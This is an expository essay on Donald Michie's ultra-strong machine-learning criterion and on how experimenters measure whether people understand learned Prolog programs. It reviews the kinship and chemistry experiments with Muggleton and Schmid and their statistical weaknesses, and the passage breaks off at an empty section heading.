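# Testing with human subjects whether people understand a learned program

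## Michie's criterion and what a learned program looks like

Some machine-learning systems turn a set of examples into a list of rules that a person can read. The list is a learned program, which a computer can run and a person can work through on paper. Computer scientists have long cited this as a reason to prefer such systems, assuming that people who can read the rules will also understand them. A few experiments have tested this assumption. In the basic design, one group of participants studies the learned program, another studies only the examples from which the machine learned, and both groups then answer questions about new cases. If the group with the program does better, they have learned something from it that they would not have learned from the examples alone.

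The idea goes back to Donald Michie (1923–2007), who worked on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and later directed machine-intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh. In 1988 he proposed that the most demanding standard for a learning machine should be that people perform better because it has taught them.

### Reading a logic program

Suppose the task is to decide, for any two members of a family, whether the first is a grandparent of the second. A neural network trained on enough labelled pairs could learn to answer correctly, and for many purposes that is all anyone wants. But a person who opened the network would find a mass of numbers, none of which corresponds to being a mother or a father. A learned program also outputs predictions, and the rules that produce them are there to read. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*,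 a paper of 2018 whose first author took his doctorate under Michie, give a short example, shown here with its lines in a different order:

```
father(john,mary).
mother(mary,harry).

p1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
p1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
p(X,Y)  :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
```

This program is written in Prolog, a logic programming language. The words `father` and `mother` are predicates, or named relations, and the first two lines are facts: John is the father of Mary, and Mary is the mother of Harry. The other three lines are rules, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma between two conditions means "and". Capital letters are variables that can stand for anybody, but the same letter stands for the same person throughout a rule. Where two rules have the same left-hand side, satisfying either is enough. So `p1(X, Y)` holds if X is Y's father or mother, and `p(X, Y)` holds if there is some Z for which `p1(X,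 Z)` and `p1(Z, Y)` both hold.

Only the last rule has p on its left, so the query p(john,harry) uses that rule, with John as X and Harry as Y. The query succeeds if both p1(john,Z) and p1(Z,harry) hold for some Z. The rule for fathers gives p1(john,mary), because father(john,mary) is among the facts, so Z can be Mary. The same rule does not give p1(mary,harry), because father(mary,harry) is not among the facts, but the rule for mothers does, because mother(mary,harry) is. The answer is therefore yes. Prolog answers no to the query p(john,mary), as it does to any query it cannot derive, because Mary is again the only candidate for Z and nothing in the program makes Mary her own parent.

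By this point most readers will have worked out that p1 is "parent" and p is "grandparent". Neither word occurs in the program.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that produces programs of this kind. An ILP system takes background knowledge, such as the facts about fathers and mothers, and positive examples of the relation to be learned, such as p(john,harry). It usually takes negative examples too, such as p(john,mary). It searches for rules that, added to the background knowledge, yield all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Muggleton and Michie (1996), in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, stressed that some ILP systems represent the examples, the background knowledge and the finished theory all as logic programs.

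The relation p1 does not appear in that input. It is an invented predicate, which Muggleton and colleagues define as a predicate defined in the learned rules but not in the background knowledge. Their approach, meta-interpretive learning, uses templates such as "P holds of X and Y if Q holds of X and Z, and R holds of Z and Y". The system tries to fill the slots with predicates it already has, and if those are not enough, it can introduce a new name and look for rules to define it. Older ILP systems such as FOIL and ALEPH cannot do this. Without p1, the grandparent program would need four rules, one each for the father's father, the father's mother, the mother's father and the mother's mother. Counting every occurrence of a predicate or variable, that program would have 36 symbols; the version with p1 has only 21, but the name p1 means nothing to a reader.

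Rules from real applications are less tidy. *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (Michie, 1995) quotes one from drug design, which an ILP system learned from test results on 55 drugs that inhibit a bacterial enzyme. The rule ranks drug A above drug B if A has a chemical group at position 3 with certain properties (small, polar, no hydrogen-bond donor), A also has some group at position 4, and B has none at position 5. The researchers picked out the features that recurred most often in 59 such rules and wrote seven consensus rules by hand. These predicted with about 85 per cent accuracy in cross-validation, compared with about 67 per cent for ILP, neural networks and regression without this manual step. This is decent evidence that specialists could use the rules, but it is not a test of understanding, because the specialists already knew a lot of chemistry and Michie gives no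 comparison with chemists who had the 55 drugs and no rules.

### Chess endings that experts could not follow

Michie took many of his examples of unreadable machines from chess. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had solved the ending of king and queen against king and rook and stored the best move for each of about four million positions in a look-up table. With best play the queen wins from all but a few starting positions, and a chess master can ordinarily guarantee the win against any opponent. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against his program, which defended with the rook by always choosing the move that delayed defeat the longest. Michie (1985) recounts that they could not win, despite many attempts. They could not have learned much from reading the program either,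 because the table has an entry for every position but contains no rules.

In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) warned that computer systems would become too complex and opaque to control unless they fit the "human window", meaning that people could follow how the systems worked. Their examples were military warning systems, nuclear power stations and financial networks.

Michie and the cognitive psychologist Jean Hayes-Michie went on to chess endings that defeat even specialists. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) calls A. J. Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar. He studied king and two bishops against king and knight, and showed partial mastery when tested on it. They then moved on to two bishops against a queen, an ending with some hundred million positions, and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide one of the longest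 solutions into phases of play. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. The US Army funded the project, whose stated aims were close to Michie's 1988 criterion. They included getting machines to form concepts for domains too complex for any human expert, and then finding ways to teach those concepts to the experts.

Putting knowledge into symbols does not by itself make it readable. Michie describes how Alen Shapiro studied the 209,718 positions of the chess ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from queening and Black has a king and a rook. A learning program used 36 basic attributes of a position to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests, with 83 nodes. Michie called it "an end-game theory for Martians". Shapiro also built a second version from the same attributes with the help of a chess master, who named eight intermediate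 concepts. For each concept, the master said which properties of a position he needed to know to judge it, and the computer then learned a small tree that combined them. The finished theory had four levels, and the computer also rendered it in English. Endgame specialists who questioned this system had the impression of a mentality that understood the ending better than they did at every level. Michie gives no figures on whether they judged positions any better afterwards.

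### The criteria of 1988

Muggleton and colleagues summarise three criteria that Michie set out in "Machine Learning in the Next Five Years", a paper for the Third European Working Session on Learning. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than people do after studying the training data alone.

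Most modern machine learning satisfies only the weak criterion, while ILP satisfies the strong one more or less by construction. Shapiro's 83-node tree also satisfies the strong criterion, since a decision tree is logically equivalent to a conditional expression in a programming language. This is why Michie needed a further criterion. Anyone can see whether a hypothesis is expressed in symbols, but its usefulness depends on the reader, so assessing it requires recruiting people and testing them.

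Much of the difficulty lies in the words "the training data alone". People shown the program must outperform people who have studied the examples, which is harder than outperforming people who have seen nothing. How much people learn from raw examples also varies enormously. In a small chess problem that Michie describes, each example consists of six numbers giving the squares of the White king, the White rook and the Black king, plus a label that marks the position as legal or illegal. Untrained people who studied such data for several hours found no meaningful pattern. Jane Mitchell, a professional data analyst free to use any statistical tools she liked, produced a complete, correct and concise theory after two days. Almost any readable program would pass the ultra-strong test if the comparison were with the untrained group, but none could if it were with Mitchell.

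The same problem also shows that a more accurate program can be harder to read. Decision trees learned from 700 positions scored no better than always guessing "legal", which is right 67 per cent of the time. When Michie and a colleague, Michael Bain, added fifteen attributes computed as differences between the six numbers, the trees classified about 98 per cent of new cases correctly, but each tree was bulky, with 40 to 50 nodes. An ILP system called CIGOL, trained on sets of 100 positions, reached 91 per cent at best, with theories that Michie thought short and clear, though incomplete. Michie's judgement is the only evidence that these theories were clearer than the trees.

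### Why accuracy became the yardstick

Even Michie did not always give the two qualities equal standing. The abstract of Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, defines machine learning by whether the information a machine delivers becomes more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to obtain, and adds intelligibility to the user as "a further desideratum". By the end of the 1990s, the standard definition no longer included intelligibility. Muggleton and colleagues cite Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook as the turning point. Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) give the version that students learned: a program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. This is roughly the weak criterion, which does not involve a human reader.

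Muggleton and colleagues argue that researchers competed on accuracy because it was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, and that this ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. The Statlog project, which ran from 1990 to 1993 across six academic and six industrial laboratories, tested about 20 algorithms on about 20 large industrial datasets. It was the largest comparison of learning algorithms up to that time, and Michie co-edited the resulting book. Muggleton and Michie later conceded that nobody in the project had tried to measure how comprehensible the results were.

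Muggleton and Michie defined an interaction with a machine as intelligible if the machine's concept descriptions stay logically equivalent to some of the user's own concepts. This definition is logically precise, but it gives an experimenter no way to find out which concepts a user has. For new knowledge in readable form, they proposed publication in refereed journals as the mark of quality. Publication shows that experts found a result worth having, but not how well other people can use it. Meanwhile, Hayes-Michie was running experiments in which people generally judged rules with more symbols to be more complex and took longer to apply them. These experiments came closer to a measurement, but they measured difficulty and made no comparison against the raw data.

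The other evidence was like an example in an appendix to Michie's 1995 paper. A hospital in Karlstad, Sweden, used learned rules to predict whether breast cancer would return within five years of surgery. The rules were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for medical specialists, and the specialists preferred them to the other methods tried because they could read the rules. This preference is useful to know, but it would have been more useful alongside the specialists' own accuracy on new patients after they had read the rules.

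Thirty years after Michie proposed the ultra-strong criterion, Muggleton and colleagues applied it to a learning system. They knew of no earlier documented attempt to do so, and they present their result as the first demonstration that a system can meet the criterion.

The criterion can be applied to automated science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) surveys machines that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their theories. Ross King took part in the early ILP work on drug design, and his robot scientist Adam, which investigated the functions of yeast genes, represented its competing hypotheses in logic. He argues that even impressive prediction does not by itself amount to scientific autonomy. His leading example is AlphaFold 2, the neural network behind a database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures. On his account, an AI scientist forms models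 that "predict and explain" what it observes. If human scientists are among those meant to understand the explanations, the ultra-strong criterion is a reasonable standard for such systems. Under that standard, a biologist who has studied the machine's theory should do better on new cases than a colleague who has studied only the measurements.

The hypothesis to test is that people perform better on unseen cases after seeing a machine-learned definition than after inspecting the training data. Muggleton and colleagues state it this way in words, but their accompanying formula uses "greater than or equal to", so a tie would count as success. Their slides on the same work use a strict inequality. Michie's wording requires the strict version, which is also the one worth testing, because if people do only as well with the program as with the examples, the program has added nothing to their understanding.

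## Turning comprehension into a score

A primary-school teacher can test whether a child has understood a short passage by asking questions about it. One such test, from an English-teaching website, has a two-sentence passage saying that people used to rank chimpanzees as the cleverest animals after man, but that dolphins may turn out to be cleverer than "these big apes". The child has to name the animals that people now think may be the cleverest. To answer, the child must work out that the big apes are the chimpanzees and then combine the two sentences. The mark is the proportion of questions the child gets right.

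Muggleton and colleagues print this test next to one on a logic program, where the passage is the grandparent program and the question is whether p(john,harry) holds. The same five researchers had used the idea a year earlier in *How does predicate invention affect human comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, 2017), which offered what they believed to be the first definition that let an experimenter measure a logic program's comprehensibility. They kept the wording in 2018, and Muggleton was still teaching it in 2024 in *Comprehensibility*, a lecture for a course on inductive programming.

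### The definition, clause by clause

The comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, or C(S, P), is the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new material. They must do so after brief study of P and without further sight of it, and the material must be a random sample from the program's domain. If n people each answer m questions, and person i gets kᵢ of them right, the estimate is

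```
C(S, P)  ≈  (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ) / (n × m)
```

*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) cites this definition to counter the claim that interpretability has no mathematical definition. The definition is precise enough to use, but it defines a quantity by a procedure, so the reliability of a published score depends on how closely the experimenter followed each clause.

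Because the definition mentions a population, a program's comprehensibility depends on who reads it. The same three lines of Prolog can score near 100 per cent with programmers and near zero with people who have never seen the notation. Muggleton and colleagues also classify predicate names by population, calling a name public if it belongs to everyone's background knowledge and private otherwise. For English speakers, `mother` is public, and `q2`, standing for the same relation, is private.

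"Brief study" has no set length. The analyst who solved Michie's chess data in two days hardly studied it briefly, but no time limit excludes her. If an experimenter lets people work at their own pace, slow and careful people will also study the program for longer than hasty ones, so the score will reflect patience as well as the program.

The condition "without further sight" makes the test measure what people have learned, because participants who can still see the rules can look up each step without learning them. Taken literally, though, the condition could turn the exercise into a memory test. The family tree in the kinship experiment has 17 people and 21 facts about who is whose father or mother, and participants need those facts to work out whether Bill is Bob's grandparent. The sensible reading is that the experimenter takes away the rules and leaves the facts.

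The researchers have not always kept this clause. Muggleton and colleagues left it out when they extended the definition to people who study either a learned program or its training examples. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) also omits it, and says that new material is "selected" from the domain, where the earlier text had specified random sampling. In 2025 Muggleton and colleagues restored both conditions.

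Random sampling keeps the experimenter from choosing cases that suit the program, even unintentionally. Accuracy on a random sample, unlike accuracy on hand-picked questions, also estimates accuracy on the whole domain.

The last clause, mean accuracy, reduces a group of people to one number. A mean of 50 per cent could come from a class in which everybody half understands the program, or from one in which half the students understand it perfectly and the rest get everything wrong. These two cases call for different remedies, so researchers need to report the spread too. Right-or-wrong marking also suits some tasks badly, so the 2025 version allows other performance scores, such as how much a participant's chosen test would narrow down the location of a fault in a circuit.

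### Companion measures

Schmid and colleagues defined four further quantities. Inspection time, T(S, P), is the mean time people spend studying the program before they apply it. Recognition, R(S, p), is the proportion of times people give the correct public name to a relation they have seen only under a private name, for example by writing "parent" for p1. Naming time, N(S, p), is how long they study the program before giving a name. Textual complexity, Sz(P), is the total number of occurrences of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables in the program.

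They made four hypotheses: comprehensibility falls as inspection time rises, rises with recognition, and falls as textual complexity rises, and recognition falls as naming time rises. They hoped that time, which any survey software records, could serve as a proxy for comprehension, which takes a set of questions to measure. They wrote the hypotheses with the proportionality sign, which means that doubling the inspection time would halve the score, but they tested statistically only the much weaker claim that the two move in opposite directions.

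Of the four, textual complexity is the easiest to obtain and the most doubtful guide to difficulty. Muggleton's lecture refers to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who holds that people understand a sentence by building models of the situations in which it would be true, and make errors when there are too many to hold in mind. For example, "not both A and B" is only one word longer than "both A and B", so a symbol count would barely distinguish them, but the longer phrase allows three situations and the shorter only one.

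### The kinship experiment of 2016

The materials were four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each program used p as the name of its relation. Ancestor is recursive, meaning that it appears in its own definition: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y.

For each relation, the researchers wrote seven questions. Five asked whether p held between two named people, with "true", "false" and "don't know" as the options. The other two asked who X could be in an expression such as p(X,bob). If p means grandparent, the right answer is both Bill and Alice. An unscored question also asked for a meaningful name for p, and for p1 where it occurred.

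In March 2016, sixteen computer science students at Imperial College London, all strong in Prolog and logic, tried the questions on paper. Thirteen answered every one correctly, and the four problems took them about twenty minutes. Most also named the relations correctly, whether the rules used `mother` and `father` or arbitrary labels. About a third made notes on their sheets, and some of the notes showed that the student had worked out what p and p1 meant before answering, without being told to.

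The main experiment followed in April with 87 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, who had each passed at least one Prolog course. Three did not finish, and the researchers excluded six for answering "don't know" to more than half the questions, which left 78. The students worked online during class, at their own pace, after practising on the relation "sibling".

The researchers varied three things in a 2 × 2 × 2 design. The names in the rules were either public or private; in the private version, `father` became `q1`, `mother` became `q2`, and the people became two-letter strings. The program either used the invented predicate `p1` or spelled everything out without it. Students were asked to name the relation either before or after the seven questions, which fits what the Imperial students had done unprompted. Each student saw only one kind of name and got the naming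 request at the same point in every problem, but had `p1` in two of the four problems.

Schmid and colleagues report mean scores out of seven, grouped by whether the student named the relation correctly. The table lists these scores with each program's textual complexity, counted from the printed rules, and the mean for all 78 students, which is the weighted average of the three naming groups' means.

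| Relation | Symbols without p1 | Symbols with p1 | Correct name: mean (students) | Wrong name: mean (students) | No name: mean (students) | All 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) | 4.2 |

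The comprehension scores are roughly 81, 84, 89 and 59 percent, and they do not follow textual complexity. Great-grandparent, whose longer version is by far the longest program in the experiment, has the highest score, and ancestor, with programs of 27 and 30 symbols, has the lowest. The comparison is complicated by the fact that every student met the problems in the order shown. Practice may have raised the score for great-grandparent, and Schmid and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may have lowered the score for ancestor. Still, recursion is a more likely cause than fatigue for a drop of about 30 percentage points between the third problem and the fourth.

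Students who gave the correct name scored higher on all four relations, by between 1 and 2.67 points, and each difference was significant at the 0.001 level. This is the clearest result of the experiment, but it does not establish that naming helps, because able students may simply do both things well. The researchers asked half the students for a name before the questions, and to their surprise this brought no general improvement. Perhaps the students who could find a name had already done so silently, as some had at Imperial.

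Score and time had a correlation of −0.38 across all the problems, so students who took longer tended to get fewer answers right. Schmid and colleagues count their first hypothesis as confirmed, although they call the same result somewhat surprising in their introduction. The correlation accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores, which is too little for an experimenter to measure time instead of asking questions.

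Students who named a relation correctly were faster than those who named it wrongly, except for ancestor, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather without p1. Many of the wrong names were close to correct. For grandparent, students wrote "grandson", "grandfather" or "parent of parent with 2 children", which stuck too closely to the tree in front of them. For ancestor, they tended to write something too broad, such as "related".

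### Public names and invented predicates

Average scores were higher with public names on all four relations. The effect was significant for grandfather (1.55 points, p = 0.03), marginal for great-grandparent (1.12 points, p = 0.069), and not significant for the other two. Muggleton and colleagues repeat these figures in the preprint of their 2018 article. In the journal version, they omit the figures but still conclude that public names help.

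For grandfather, the benefit of public names also depended on whether the program contained p1 (an interaction of −2.52 points, p = 0.017). On the usual reading of such coefficients, public names raised scores by about a point and a half in one version of the program and lowered them by about a point in the other. That would be a strange thing for familiar words to do, and the printed programs suggest one possible reason:

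```
% grandfather without p1
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).   % mother's father
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).   % father's father

% grandfather with p1 (p1 = parent)
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

The two versions define different relations. Without p1, X is the father of one of Y's parents, which is what "grandfather" means. With p1, X is a parent of Y's father, so X can be a grandmother but not a grandfather on the mother's side. In the experiment's family tree, Matilda is the mother of John, who is the father of Harry, so the version with p1 makes her Harry's "grandfather". It also fails to make Jake the grandfather of Ted, whose mother is Jake's daughter. To define grandfather, the version with p1 would need `father(X,Z), p1(Z,Y)`.

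The error may be only in the printed figure. But if the students saw the same rule, some of them had a program that "grandfather" does not describe, which could help explain why only 28 of the 78 named this relation correctly. Either way, the one clearly significant effect of public names comes from the problem whose materials are in doubt, so the evidence from this experiment is weaker than the stated conclusion suggests.

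The evidence on invented predicates is weaker still. The researchers expected p1 to help by making programs shorter, so they focused on great-grandparent, where it cuts the program from 96 symbols to 24. They found a benefit of 1.59 points (p = 0.09), and only among students who had private names and who named the relation after the questions. With 78 students spread over the conditions, that comparison involves about ten people in each group. Schmid and colleagues argue that a shorter program had the most room to help in this condition because it was the hardest, with neither familiar words nor a prompt to think about meaning. This is plausible, but the result misses the conventional 0.05 threshold, and they offered the explanation alongside the result rather than before it. They record the hypothesis as partially confirmed, but "undecided" would be fairer, especially since the highest scores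 on ancestor came from students with private names and no p1.

### Where the procedure departed from the definition

For each problem, the first page showed the facts, the family tree and the rules. The next page showed all of this again, plus either the first question or the request for a name. Students therefore had the program in view for at least part of the test, but the definition requires them to work without seeing it again. At Imperial, the students also wrote their notes on the answer sheets while they worked. To that extent, the scores measure how well people can use a program they are looking at, which is easier than using one from memory.

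The recorded time has a similar problem. By definition, inspection time ends when a person starts to apply the program, but the software timed students from when the problem appeared until they had answered the seven questions. The correlation of −0.38 therefore relates accuracy to the combined time for reading and answering, and a student who read the rules quickly but answered slowly would look the same as one who read slowly but answered quickly.

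The researchers also did not draw the questions at random. The answer to four of the five true-or-false items for grandparent is "true", but only 16 of the 272 ordered pairs of different people in the tree are grandparent and grandchild. There are good reasons to avoid a sample of almost all negatives, but the score on a chosen set does not estimate accuracy over the domain.

Dropping the six students who kept answering "don't know" changes the population. They had taken the Prolog course and sat the test, and readers who cannot use the program at all should receive low comprehension scores. If the exclusion rule applied to the 28 scored questions, none of the six can have got more than 13 right, and including them would lower the overall mean from about 79 per cent to between 73 and 76.

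The choice of population mattered even among people who know Prolog. The Imperial students scored so close to the maximum that neither public names nor p1 made a visible difference, while the Osnabrück students had room to improve. Schmid and colleagues expect that novices might show stronger or different effects, so the scores are best read as applying to students with about a term of Prolog.

### What a high score can mean

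People can score well by working as a Prolog interpreter does, matching the query to a rule, looking up the facts, and repeating. This takes care but no understanding of what the program is about. Muggleton's lecture illustrates this with sentences built from Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. Anyone told that both "twas brillig" and "the slithy toves did gyre" can confirm that the toves gyred without knowing what a tove is. The wording of the later papers fits this kind of competence. Ai and colleagues describe their measures as estimating how far people can simulate a learning algorithm's output, and *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) also refers to what people can simulate.

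The kinship scores provide some evidence of such rule-following. The 18 students who gave great-grandparent a wrong name still averaged 5.78 out of seven. They had not identified the relation, or at least could not put it into words, but they could mostly work out whether it held. For ancestor, where tracing the rule means applying it repeatedly, students who gave a wrong name averaged only 3.08.

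Other students probably stopped using the program as soon as they recognised it. Once somebody has written "grandparent" next to p, they can answer the remaining questions from what they already know about families. A high score then shows that the program was clear enough for the reader to recognise a concept they already had. Schmid and colleagues acknowledged that all four relations were familiar and planned to test unfamiliar ones, which they later did by disguising grandparent as a chemical reaction.

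A student can also get a respectable score with the wrong concept. Suppose a student takes the grandparent program to mean "grandfather". The student will wrongly reject Mary as a grandparent of Jo and miss Alice as a grandparent of Bob, but will get the other five answers right. Participants who named the program wrongly averaged almost exactly five out of seven on this problem, though they did not all make this mistake, so the match may be a coincidence.

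A comprehension score can also miss whether people understand why a rule holds. Kinship rules can't be used to test this, because a grandparent is a parent's parent by definition and there is nothing more to explain. With the drug-design rule that Michie quoted, a reader could apply the conditions on positions 3, 4 and 5 to every new pair of drugs without error, and so get a perfect score, without knowing why a small polar group at position 3 makes a drug more active. If the enzyme changed slightly, this reader could not judge whether the rule was still likely to work, but a chemist who understood the binding might be able to.

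How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Michie's ultra-strong criterion, as Schmid and colleagues quote it, requires the machine's communication to be "operationally effective", and a person who applies a rule correctly meets that requirement even if they can't explain it. To support the stronger claim that people understand the program, an experimenter needs questions on which methods that usually all give the right answer would give different answers. The faulty grandfather rule would make a good question if it were used on purpose. Someone who traced the rule would accept Matilda and Harry, while someone who glanced at it and assumed it meant "grandfather" would reject them.

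Enforcing the ban on looking at the program again would also help, particularly with a long program. A student could memorise the 24-symbol version of great-grandparent by rote and run it mentally. Hardly anyone could do that with the longer version, which has eight rules and 96 symbols. But a student who had noticed that the eight rules list every combination of mother and father over three generations would only need to remember that one sentence.

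## Comparing the program with the raw data

Every student in the kinship experiment had a program to read, and they averaged about 84 per cent on the grandparent problem. But they may not have needed the program. If another class had received the family tree and a few labelled pairs instead of the program (for example, that p holds for Bill and Bob but not for Bob and Bill), many of those students would probably have thought of grandparents and done just as well.

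The score of people who are shown the program reflects what they learned from it, what they already knew, and what they could have worked out from examples. To separate these, an experimenter needs a self-learning group from the same population that studies only the training examples. If the explained group, which sees the program, scores 80 per cent and the self-learning group scores 30, the program helped a lot. If the self-learning group also scores 80, the program didn't help, and if it scores 95, people did better without the program.

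### The explanatory effect

Muggleton and colleagues defined the two scores in 2018. The unaided score is the comprehension score of people who have studied a set of examples without seeing the definition behind them. The machine-aided score is that of people who have studied the program that a learning algorithm produced from the same examples. Two years later Ai and colleagues subtracted one from the other and called the result the explanatory effect:

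```
E_ex  =  C_ex  −  C
```

Here E_ex is the explanatory effect and C is the unaided score. C_ex is the machine-aided score, but here people may study an explanation made from the program, in words or pictures, instead of the program itself. Ai and colleagues call the learned program beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if the effect is negative. Otherwise they say the program has no observable effect.

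Taken literally, this would make almost every program beneficial or harmful, because two groups of twenty people rarely have exactly the same average, even after studying identical material. The version that Muggleton and colleagues published in 2025 makes a positive effect necessary for ultra-strong learning. It also requires statistical tests and two separate random samples of people, similar in size and sufficiently large. The earlier definitions do not mention separate samples, so an experimenter following them could test the same people twice.

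The effect depends as much on the self-learning group as on the program. If the self-learners score 90 per cent, the effect can't exceed 10 points, however clear the program is, but if they score 20 per cent, even a mediocre program can look impressive. An experimenter could get a large effect by choosing data like Michie's chess positions, from which untrained people learned very little. King words the criterion as improving people's performance beyond what they "could achieve" without such help. Read strictly, that is much harder to meet than beating what a group of students did achieve in part of a lecture. An experiment can give self-learners enough examples and a layout that doesn't hide the pattern, though it can't give them unlimited time.

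### The chemistry experiment

Muggleton and colleagues ran their comparison in December 2016 with 43 undergraduates in cognitive science at Osnabrück. The students had a good background in Prolog and logic but none in ILP. They took part on their own computers during a lecture, and the session lasted about 20 minutes.

The students were asked to imagine working in a chemical laboratory that had tested substances called aa, ab and so on for two reactions, q1 and q2. The fact `q1(ab,ac)` meant that ab was a substrate, or starting material, of reaction q1, and ac a product. There were 21 such observations. A second list gave pairs of substances that the laboratory had tested for an exothermic reaction, one that releases energy as heat or light. The students then read that a new computer program had returned four rules. The first was `exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y)`, which makes X and Y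 exothermic if one q1 step leads from X to some Z and another leads from Z to Y. The other three rules replaced the two q1 steps with q1 then q2, q2 then q2, and q2 then q1.

The rules came from Metagol, an ILP system based on meta-interpretive learning. Under these rules, X and Y are exothermic if exactly two reaction steps lead from X to Y, whichever reactions those steps use. For example, ac and an are exothermic because q2 turns ac into ag and q1 turns ag into an. This is the grandparent relation, renamed to stop students from relying on what they know about families.

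The researchers randomly assigned the students to two groups. After a practice problem about toy blocks, the 22 students in the first group saw the observations and the test results without the rules. They tried to describe what made a pair exothermic, either in Prolog or in ordinary language, and then took a test of seven questions with the same structure as the kinship questions. They then saw the rules and took a second test of the same form. The 21 students in the second group started with an unrelated task, to match the first group's time and mental effort. They then did the practice problem, saw the rules and took only the second test.

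Of the 22 students who looked for the rule, 13 wrote an answer, and one was correct. Some of the wrong answers were partly right. One student wrote that a pair is exothermic if a q2 step leads to a q1 step. This is one of the four rules and fits the first two exothermic pairs on the printed list, but none of the other three. Another student described two kinds of pair that are not exothermic and counted every other pair as exothermic. That definition matches eight of the ten test results. It fails for the pair ab and aq, which are three steps apart, and the pair an and ac, which are two steps apart but in the wrong order.

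Without the student who found the rule, the first group averaged 1.76 out of seven before seeing the rules (standard deviation, SD, 2.07) and 5.24 afterwards (SD 1.92). The group that received the rules from the start averaged 4.33 (SD 2.39).

### The same people or different people

These three averages allow three comparisons. The intervals in the table come from the published means, standard deviations and test statistic.

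| Comparison | Mean scores out of 7 | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same students before and after seeing the rules | 1.76 and 5.24 | 3.48 | 2.5 to 4.4 |
| Students with only the data, and other students with the rules | 1.76 and 4.33 | 2.57 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| Both groups after seeing the rules | 4.33 and 5.24 | 0.91 | −0.4 to 2.3 |

Muggleton and colleagues base their argument on the first comparison, for which they report a very clear result (t = 7.63, p < 0.001). This comparison shows the largest difference, but it can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of practice. By the second test, these students had already answered seven questions of the same form, spent longer with the observations and tried to find the rule for themselves. They might have improved somewhat without seeing the rules. A third group that took both tests with only the data would have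 shown by how much.

The second comparison avoids this problem, because each student is taking the test for the first time. It also matches the 2025 definition of the explanatory effect, which requires two separate groups. The calculation is short:

```
difference      =  4.33 − 1.76                  =  2.57
standard error  =  √(2.07²/21 + 2.39²/21)       ≈  0.69
t               =  2.57 / 0.69                  ≈  3.7
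95% interval    =  2.57 ± 2.02 × 0.69           ≈  1.2 to 4.0
```

The standard error is the amount by which such a difference would typically vary if the experiment were repeated with new students. If the rules had no effect, a difference 3.7 times that size would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The score rose from 25% with the data to 62% with the rules, an explanatory effect of 37 percentage points, and the rules eliminated about half of the errors. Because there were so few students, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 57 points.

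The difference of 0.91 between the two groups' final scores is about a quarter of the before-and-after gain. Muggleton and colleagues predicted that the groups would have equal final scores, and they found no significant difference (p = 0.119). But the interval includes both no benefit and a benefit of two points, so the result is poor evidence that practice made no difference. Perhaps struggling with the data prepared the first group to understand the rules when it received them. The unrelated task may also have tired the other group, in which case 4.33 is too low and the rules helped more than the second comparison suggests.

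The second comparison may also exaggerate the effect. The students in the first group took their first test just after trying to write a rule, and nine of the 22 had written nothing, so some may have given up. The group's average of 1.76 is lower than random guessing would produce, so it probably doesn't reflect only what they had learned.

Dropping the student who found the rule also favours the program. This student got full marks on both tests, and the unaided score is supposed to include people who succeed unaided. Putting the student back raises the self-learners' average to about 2.0 and reduces the difference to about 2.3, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.8 that still excludes zero.

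In their later work on games, Ai and colleagues used a design that deals with practice better. All their participants answered 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards, the later ones being rotated and flipped versions of the earlier. During training everyone chose between two moves in nine positions and then learned which move was right, but only the explained group also saw explanations made from the learned program. An experimenter can then subtract the self-learning group's gain from the explained group's gain:

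```
(after − before) with explanations  −  (after − before) without
```

Any effects of practice, fatigue and feedback that are equal in both groups cancel out. The first test also shows whether the groups started at the same level, which random assignment does not guarantee when groups are small. Sumers (2023) also measured learners' starting point in an experiment on teaching between people, in which teachers used either demonstration or language. Learners first collected objects according to their own beliefs about which ones were good. They averaged −0.09 on that first trial, and most chose at random. In the chemistry experiment, by contrast, the group that received the rules immediately took no earlier test, so its starting level is unknown.

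### What else could explain the difference

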